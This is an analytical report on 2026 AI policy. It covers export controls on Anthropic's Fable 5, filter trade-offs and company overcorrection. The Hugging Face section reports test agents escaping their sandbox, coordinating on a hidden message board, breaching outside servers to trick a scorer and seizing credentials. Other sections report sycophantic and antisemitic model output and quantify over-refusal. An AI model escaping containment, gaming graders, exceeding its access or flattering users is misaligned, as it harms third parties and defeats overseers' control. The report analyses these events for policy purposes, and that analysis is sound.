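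Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners of every nationality. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to a technology isn't the same as receiving it. Commerce could reply that access is enough to copy a model through distillation, a danger Anthropic often warns about. But the deemed export rule expressly excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A customer sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

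An order can rest on doubtful legal ground and still do more good than harm, so the four practical checks are worth applying separately.

The incident rate can't show whether the controls reduced harm. Anthropic had heard of no harmful use before the controls, Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and nobody has published a count of attacks that used it afterward. Measuring any benefit therefore requires estimating what criminals would have done without them.

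That estimate depends heavily on whether criminals could have switched to another model. Suppose access to Fable 5 gave them a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage over the 18 days. The controls averted an expected $100 million of harm if no other model could help them, but only $5 million if 95% of the danger remained because they could use other models. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the comparison with other models is so important, even if the possible damage is enormous.

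The kinds of harm are clearer than their size. Anthropic's customers lost access to its best public model for 18 days but could still use Claude Opus 4.8, so their loss was the difference between the two models. Trust also suffered. Sobhan reports that European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason to reduce Europe's dependence on American AI. Researchers may also have become warier of reporting flaws to officials.

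Security experts complained most about the loss to defenders. By the evening of June 14, more than 40 of them, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, had signed an open letter organized by Stamos. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the signatories called on the administration to "Free Fable". They argued that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris acknowledged that most signatories hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of how they used such models than of what Amazon had found.

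The letter's central argument is also in tension with itself. If competing models were just as good, defenders could have switched to them as easily as attackers could, and the controls did little harm. But the letter also says the controls took away "the best models", which means attackers may have lost something too. The tension largely disappears in the case of Mythos 5, because vetted companies were using it to repair important software, while ordinary criminals had never had access to it. Removing it therefore hurt defenders much more than attackers.

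It is also hard to explain why the controls covered Mythos 5. Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 was supposed to have fewer safeguards for the Glasswing partners. The government objected to who had access to Mythos, and by Anthropic's account it had already solved one such problem by asking for a single company's removal. Officials could have asked for more removals and let the American partners keep their access. On June 26 they restored access to more than 100 American organizations, which suggests that these had never been the main worry.

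Commerce could have taken a narrower measure against Fable 5 by giving Anthropic the evidence and a few days to respond, with the license requirement taking effect only if the company did nothing. Officials say they tried persuasion first, and a company that won't withdraw a product has to expect an order. But a 90-minute deadline left no time to train or test a filter. Waiting a few more days would have exposed the public to a technique that, as far as anyone has shown, added nothing to what other models already offered.

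Limiting the order to hostile countries would have spared most customers but achieved little. Anthropic was already blocking adversaries, according to Axios, and R Street points out that a user can disguise their location or ask someone in the United States to pass on the answers. Restricting everyone by nationality didn't solve this either, and it reduced the danger only because Anthropic had to shut the models down to comply.

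The controls seem to have been useful to the government mainly as leverage, judging by its conditions for lifting them. One condition was a new filter, which closed the hole. But Anthropic says that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did reach that view, the filter can hardly have made an intolerable product safe. Under the other conditions, the government got commitments on future cooperation that went well beyond Amazon's finding.

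Critics also suspected that the controls were revenge against Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company, and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised questions about its motives. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, couldn't tell whether the controls were a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. An official told Axios that other models were exempt because none had reached the level of Mythos. That explanation fits the underlying model's capability but not the behavior in Amazon's report, which other models could reproduce.

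The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that its order to Anthropic wasn't purely a vendetta, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House. But OpenAI got its request before launch and had time to arrange a preview, while the order to Anthropic took effect at once. Hostility toward Anthropic may have made the government less patient without being the reason for its concern. Whatever the motive, the controls were poorly suited to the danger, and on the available evidence they were an overcorrection.

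### Is the review system justified?

The administration finished its voluntary review framework in early August but didn't publish it. Sources described the contents in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials from several agencies would test a model in a secure environment for up to 30 days before release, with a log of everyone who used it. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term.

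Testing models before release makes sense. A delay disrupts far fewer people than a recall, because customers haven't yet built their work around the product. Officials also have more than minutes to look into a report like Amazon's. The 12-day preview of GPT-5.6 was a much smaller burden than the shutdown of Fable 5. Government testers may also know which flaws a foreign intelligence service would want to exploit, something a developer can't easily find out.

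There is more reason to doubt that the system is voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that no company will refuse a review after seeing what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI called its own limited launch voluntary (Fortune, 2026), but its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it as "bad news". A company can agree to a request and still fear what would follow a refusal. The administration official who spoke to Axios in June said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration.

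A mandatory system isn't necessarily bad. Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe models, and so does the Center for American Progress. The center accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, but a legal power would have limits that an informal one lacks. The center wants any restriction to be temporary, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. Without such rules, it warns, a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delay a company's product to help its competitor.

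Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn what it fears most. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the June order classifies the tests and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework. The government could tell companies who will decide, by when and how to appeal without revealing the test questions. Even the companies involved had trouble finding this out. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they couldn't scan or photograph the final text at an August meeting, and that one source summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". That version also had no process for reporting incidents publicly, a gap that the Hugging Face breach had just exposed.

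Objections came from across the political spectrum. In an August 3 letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), five Democratic senators acknowledged that the June controls may have responded to a real danger, but asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability and how a company could challenge a decision. They also argued that unpredictable rules would push customers toward Chinese models. Their evidence, which included one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubling after the controls, was thin, but a business that could lose its software overnight would have good reason to arrange a backup.

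In September, 28 organizations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, released by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they added that rules shared only with the largest developers put smaller ones at a disadvantage. The framework was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders may also have less evidence for judging the reviews. In a June letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results.

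The framework's largest gap is its exclusion of open models, whose weights anyone can download. The exclusion spares small developers and academic researchers a burden, and the best open models have so far trailed the best closed ones. But Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off in an evening, while the developer of an open model can't recall downloaded copies. If a 30-day review before release is justified for a model that its developer can withdraw, it is at least as justified for an equally capable model that can't be withdrawn.

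## What changed after AI agents broke into Hugging Face?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face. Nobody had directed them to do it. According to Liu, Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. He said roughly 1,200 of them joined an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the breach. Those 700 were 7% of all the agents but 58% of those on the board.

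The agents were working on 898 hacking problems, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated and found that the agents could already produce answers by cheating. The agents entered Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers, although news reports commonly described the breach as an attempt to steal the answers. OpenAI's own scorer didn't check how an agent had reached its answer, so the break-in couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

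The agents did real but limited damage. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name. Inside OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to a research cluster, though OpenAI says they didn't affect its customers' data.

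### Three chances to stop the test

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using the board to move through OpenAI's network, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. On July 4, heavy activity by the agents crashed the system that hosted the board. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. The agents had a new board by July 8 and had broken into Hugging Face within days. OpenAI didn't connect them to the breach until July 20.

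The June 27 decision looks like an underreaction, even without hindsight. Staff already knew that agents were moving through the network by a route nobody had approved. Stopping a test loses some computing time and delays the work, but engineers can restart it once they understand the problem. The company made the decision before any publicity, when it had the most information and the easiest remedy.

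### Responses from July to December

| Date in 2026 | Response | Is it binding? | Latest known status | Link to the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act, House | Only if it becomes law | In committee in late November | Direct |
| July 28 | "Pacing the Frontier" statement | No | A request to the US government | Partial, since similar calls came earlier |
| July and August | OpenAI's training pause | No | Two-week pause over, largest run still on hold in late August | One of two stated reasons |
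| After July | Anthropic's partial pauses | No | Mostly over | Indirect, since Anthropic had incidents of its own |
| Late August | Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI | Yes, for handing over evidence | Part of a state investigation | Direct |
| September 3 | Stop Rogue AI Act, House | Mostly voluntary even if it becomes law | Not law | Partial, since it addresses rogue agents generally |
| September 10 | Senator Hawley's inquiry | No, it began with a letter | Hearing held September 30 | Direct |
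| September 29 | Lawsuit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Only if the court grants an injunction | OpenAI disputes it | Direct |
| September 29 | White House accord | No | First deadlines on December 31 | Unclear |

Of the measures in the table, only the subpoena already had legal force. It requires OpenAI to provide evidence, but not to change how it tests models.

### What the companies changed

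OpenAI made the changes that best fit the cause. It stopped the tests, locked away the research model that had led the attack, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the breach and early evidence that Astra, a then-forthcoming model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI might therefore have slowed down that summer even without the breach. It has since released Astra models to the public.

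The more lasting changes concern monitoring. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct but hadn't run it on these tests. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach, uses tools in training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, a rule that directly addresses the mistake of June 27.

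OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate is generous, because the company used its knowledge of the incident to improve detection of such behavior. The June 27 alert also shows that detection isn't enough if people let the test continue. Monitoring still looks worthwhile. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored, which is substantial but far less of a burden than stopping the work altogether.

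Anthropic's pauses were narrower. It disclosed in July that its models had taken unauthorized actions in three outside tests, including one in which a misconfigured test environment was open to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Most of the training has resumed, though some high-risk environments remained off until staff could review them or update the monitoring.

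Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had argued that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed its planned safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The two positions are compatible, since a company can pause one risky kind of training without halting work on a model. But outsiders had little means of checking either company's judgment. Even the independent investigators of the breach, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), worked at OpenAI's offices for only six days in total, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, which left out the missed alert.

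### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to create ways of slowing AI development, especially of AI systems that build their own successors. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they didn't ask any company to slow down now.

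The breach gave the statement urgency, but the idea was older. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on June 4, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories argue that a company loses ground to its rivals if it slows down alone, so each keeps going even if all of them would prefer to slow down.

The signatories agreed on little else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments they posted with their names. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he believes a planned approach is better than a panicked response to a crisis. Kingdon's theory of policy windows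 supports Sawyer's reasoning.

Talk of a slowdown also created a legal risk. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

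Public support for a policy is much weaker evidence of a conspiracy than a private deal to delay products would be. But the subscribers have raised a real problem, because a joint slowdown would limit what competing companies offer customers, as a cartel does, and a court can't simply take the companies' word that safety is the reason. A scheme that the government sets up and supervises would be easier to defend, and is closer to what the signatories requested.

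### What Congress proposed

Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers. It would also require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November, although Lieu hoped to pass it by the end of the year.

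The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. It covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve systems that a company offers to others. The breach began in a structured test, and the model that led it was for internal use. A lawyer could argue that the bill would still apply, because agents attacking another company are no longer inside a test and GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. The bill also leaves some details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

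Testing is exempt for a good reason. Developers test models partly to provoke dangerous behavior, and a duty to report every result could discourage them from looking for it. But Congress could cover the breach with a small change, keeping the exemption for behavior that stays inside the test and dropping it when a model enters someone else's computers.

A shutdown requirement wouldn't have fixed the main problem either, because OpenAI could already stop its models and did so once it understood what they were doing. The requirement might matter more in a future incident. The agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure and obtained credentials for its security monitoring, so future agents might be able to interfere with the system meant to stop them.

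The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, is aimed instead at organizations that use AI agents. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for these organizations, covering tamper-proof logs of what agents do and an up-to-date inventory of them. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. Such logs could help a hospital or bank that uses agents. They would help less when a developer's unreleased agents attack somebody else, and OpenAI's trouble came more from failing to act on its records than from lacking them.

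Senators tried to pass AI bills faster and failed. On September 16, John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to approve his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which allows a single senator to block a bill. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Two weeks later, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The Senate never held an ordinary vote on either bill, so these defeats don't show that most senators opposed them.

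The House is also divided over state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on overseeing the most advanced AI, would stop states from imposing certain new duties on developers, including outside audits and incident reports. The bill grew out of a June draft that predates the breach. Lieu opposes treating federal standards as a maximum. In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand. The breach drew attention to AI legislation but didn't settle the older dispute over whether Congress or the states should write the rules.

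### Hearings, suits and promises

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry in September and gave OpenAI until October 1 to provide internal communications and explain its leaders' decisions. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that he accused the company of withholding important details and giving the outside investigators too little access. A resignation that week also contributed to the timing. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly quit, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and Hawley cited the warning in his letter.

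Altman declined an invitation to testify at the September 30 hearing, according to Hawley. Testimony there put the scale of the breach on the public record, but the hearing imposed no duties on anyone.

The LASST lawsuit could do so sooner than Congress. The group argues that OpenAI violated California's computer-access law and is seeking an injunction, not money. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit" but accepts that the breach was serious. An injunction would let a judge punish a repeat offense, but it wouldn't specify which safeguards OpenAI should use. LASST may also have to explain why it should bring the case when Hugging Face was the victim.

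The White House accord, signed the same day, is broader and weaker. The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. The accord followed a meeting between Trump and company leaders. The Fable 5 controls and the breach had both come that summer, so it's hard to say how much the breach contributed to the accord.

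The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the White House announced that each company would form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and publish a timeline for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. It also matters whether they will examine internal tests, because this breach occurred during internal testing, which an audit limited to released products would miss.

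### Was the response too weak?

Many AI safety researchers saw the breach as a warning shot. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told the Senate hearing, "These are our warning shots." One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the breach was a major warning shot and might be the last. OpenAI itself used the term. Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest, announcing a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026).

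The breach met most of the criteria that advocates of a halt had set for a useful warning shot. It was sudden, nobody disputed that AI had caused it, and Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". More than four months later, it had produced no binding federal rule. That counts against the hope that one clear warning will overcome the usual political obstacles, though four months isn't long for Congress. The TAKE IT DOWN Act took about 19 months to become law after the Westfield case, even though the victims were far more sympathetic and there was almost no opposition.

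Other critics saw the proposals as overreaction. Charles (2026) warned in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that the House bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". Bolt (2026) argued in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* that Paul was right to stop the Senate version. Fear of arbitrary shutdowns is reasonable after the Fable 5 controls, but a statute that defined an emergency narrowly could protect companies better than officials' existing powers do.

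Some people also suspected that the alarm served the largest companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* mentions a "conspiracy theory" that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize it, but Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. A coordinated slowdown could protect today's leaders from competitors, so their involvement is a reason to examine the details. The suspicion fits the Kill Switch Act less well, because the act would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It would therefore burden the leaders but not small competitors.

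At the hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said that China wouldn't pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego replied that a government that tightly controls the internet was unlikely to let rogue agents run loose. China's behavior matters a great deal to whether the United States should halt AI development. The case for narrower remedies, such as having OpenAI monitor its tests and report a break-in, depends much less on China because they would slow American companies only a little.

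Hawley preferred liability, which he summarized as "if you break it, you pay for it." Under liability, officials don't have to decide which safeguards are best. Suppose a test has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of damage to outsiders, an expected loss of $10 million. A developer that always had to pay for the damage would gain from spending up to $10 million to prevent it. If victims could trace only half of such incidents to the developer, that limit would fall to $5 million. Tracing can be difficult. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but didn't know whose agent it was until OpenAI told it.

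Liability also depends on the legal standard. Under negligence law, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care, and the June 27 alert would be useful evidence. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators to consider strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, when agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach apparently did none of these things. Compensation for its modest damage might be too small to deter a company with billions of dollars at stake, although the next breach could cause much more damage.

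The available evidence suggests that the federal government underreacted, but that shutting down OpenAI would have been a poor remedy. The government lacked a narrow rule requiring developers to monitor tests of models that can hack, stop the tests when they can't explain a serious alert, and report any entry into outside systems. OpenAI adopted most of these measures itself and was willing to accept the burden. A rule would have extended them to companies that hadn't yet had an embarrassing breach, and kept them in force after the embarrassment faded. After the Tempe crash, federal officials similarly left safety assessments for self-driving cars voluntary.

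### Why did Fable 5 get harsher treatment?

Washington acted much faster over the Fable 5 demonstration than over the actual break-in at Hugging Face. The best explanation is that there was little left to stop in July. By the time OpenAI announced its role in the breach, the attack was over and the company had deactivated, encrypted and restricted access to the main model responsible. Fable 5, by contrast, was on sale, and officials believed people could misuse it at any moment.

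That explanation doesn't cover GPT-5.6 Sol. The administration had cleared its broad launch on July 8, and officials left it on sale even though its agents had reproduced one of the attack methods and copied the private test data. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal setup can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during such a test, which is a good reason not to withdraw the product. But the company didn't publish that figure until August 26, five weeks after its disclosure, whereas officials had given Anthropic 90 minutes in June.

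The government's legal powers also differed between the two cases, though less than they seem to. Export controls suit a product with foreign customers, and no federal agency had an obvious power to stop a company's internal tests. But the June order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the Commerce Department could have tried a similar order to keep OpenAI's foreign staff away from its research models. That would have been a clumsy and perhaps unlawful way to obtain better monitoring, but officials had acted a month earlier despite the same objections.

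Politics probably contributed, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration. Anthropic's incidents offer a rough test of how much. If hostility toward Anthropic had been the main cause of the June order, its admission that its models had entered outside systems would have given officials a good excuse for another. No new order is publicly known. But by then Anthropic had promised the cooperation officials wanted, so they had less to gain from punishing it.

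The victim's identity may also have mattered. In June, the Treasury secretary was worried about banks, whose failure would hurt millions of people. In July, the main victim was a technology company that had itself contained the attack and published an account of it. No member of the public had lost savings or medical treatment, so senators had only experts to present on camera.

None of these explanations shows why there was still no binding rule months later, when officials had OpenAI's full report and no emergency to manage. Part of the reason is that the administration preferred voluntary measures. In early September, American officials were urging other members of the G20, a group of major economies, to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI.

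## Do AI companies overcorrect after a public failure?

A company can change its AI product the same day a failure becomes public, while a government needs legal authority before it can act. Most chatbots follow a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the company places before every conversation, and an employee can edit it in minutes. Switching off a feature or tightening a filter takes hours or days. Retraining the model takes much longer, so a company's first response to bad publicity is usually quick and blunt.

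Such responses can be expected to go too far because public failures are easier to see than wrongly refused requests. A public failure comes with a screenshot and often a victim. A wrong refusal leaves almost no trace, because the user accepts a worse answer or tries another chatbot, and nobody writes a news story about it. But companies also want people to keep using their products, so they closely measure what users like. A company watching these measurements may quickly see that a product has become less popular without noticing when it has become dangerous.

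### GPT-2 and Gemini's images

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for spam and disinformation. The decision did not follow a public failure. OpenAI released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two Brown University graduates had published their own version.

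The fear now looks exaggerated, at least for that model, and critics said at the time that the announcement was partly a publicity stunt. Still, the precaution was a small burden. Researchers waited nine months for the model, which OpenAI could never have recalled once people had downloaded it. The delay probably prevented little harm, but OpenAI couldn't have known that in February.

Older image generators tended to draw executives as white men, so Google tuned Gemini to show a wider range of people. In February 2024, users found that it also did this for Nazi soldiers and America's founders. Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people about three weeks after launching the feature, Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports two causes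 from the same statement. Google had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become far more cautious than intended, so it refused harmless requests.

Google restored images of people in late August 2024, at first only for paying subscribers. A six-month halt is long for a fault that injured nobody, especially when most requests for pictures of people have nothing to do with history. But Google also had financial losses to consider, since Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4% on the first trading day after Google explained the fault. The pause may have been sensible for Google but excessive for its users, though they could easily use a competitor's image generator in the meantime.

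### The update that flattered everyone

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company missed a danger because users liked the product. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

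OpenAI trains such a model partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a new score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

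Before launch, standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company decided that the users' reactions outweighed the testers' doubts. None of the checks required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for its models included a section against sycophancy.

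By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This response was proportionate because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they lost very little by going back to the old version.

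OpenAI also changed how it approves updates. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try updates early, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations. Most importantly, it promised to treat bad behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as a reason to block a launch even when user tests look good. This addresses the decision that went wrong, whereas a sycophancy test alone would mainly catch the same fault again. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has kept this promise, because a blocked launch may never become public.

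### Grok's antisemitic posts

xAI's handling of Grok is better evidence of companies doing too little. In May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and promised to publish its prompts, review changes to them and monitor Grok around the clock.

On July 8, less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. xAI deleted posts, temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text, and removed an instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Four days later the company apologized. It said that an update had brought back old instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people, and that these had been active for 16 hours. xAI removed them and reorganized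 the system to prevent it from happening again.

These repairs were quick and narrow, and there is little sign that they made Grok less useful. The weakness was in xAI's process. The measures it promised in May should have caught a bad change to the instructions before it reached millions of people, or at least well before 16 hours had passed. Publishing the prompts let outsiders see the "politically incorrect" line appear and disappear, but the old instructions that xAI later blamed were in a different part of the system. Six months later, people were using Grok to undress real women and children in photographs. This was a different fault, but it too reached the public before xAI had adequate safeguards.

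### How many harmless requests is one dangerous request worth?

Most kinds of overcorrection by a company are hard to measure, but over-refusal, a model's refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, can be counted. A filter makes two kinds of error:

- The **false-negative rate** is the share of dangerous requests that it lets through.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless requests that it blocks.

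Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of them while wrongly blocking 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones.

**dangerous requests stopped = 100 × 95% = 95**

**harmless requests blocked = 999,900 × 1% = 9,999**

**harmless requests blocked for each dangerous one stopped = 9,999 ÷ 95 ≈ 105**

About 99% of the people this filter blocks have done nothing wrong, even though its error rate is only 1%. The filter may still be worth having. If a wrongful block does $1 of harm to the user, the filter does more good than harm as long as stopping a dangerous request prevents more than about $105 of harm on average. Blocking help with a biological weapon easily meets that threshold, but blocking a request that any other chatbot would answer probably doesn't.

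Companies that react to a failure usually have a filter already and are deciding whether to tighten it. Tightening blocks more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one it stops than the filter's average suggests. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and a stricter setting raises the share of dangerous requests caught from 95% to 99% but the share of harmless requests blocked from 1% to 5%. For every million requests, the stricter setting stops four more dangerous ones and blocks 39,996 more harmless ones, or about 10,000 for each additional dangerous request stopped.

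Better filters can reduce both successful jailbreaks and unnecessary refusals. In early 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that a new type of filter cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. An earlier version of the filter had refused far too many requests. Anthropic also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor.

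By 2026, over-refusal seemed to have almost disappeared on the usual tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that, without a system prompt, Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.40% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects across seven languages, Opus 4.8 refused 0.35% and Fable 5 refused 0.01%. In Anthropic's own app, where the system prompt adds safety instructions, Fable 5 refused 0.49%. The app's setup also raised the share of harmful requests that Fable 5 handled safely from 96.9% to 98.5%.

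### Fable 5's false blocks

People who used Fable 5 for biology had a very different experience from the one those figures suggest. Anthropic had added separate filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and when one triggered, the weaker Opus 4.8 usually answered instead. A test that counts refusals can miss this, because the user still gets an answer. A filter that limited help with building advanced AI models was initially hidden from users, but Anthropic made it visible within days of the launch after criticism. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), while warning that users might see more false positives. Hidden limits are a particularly bad form of over-refusal because users can't complain about limits they don't know about.

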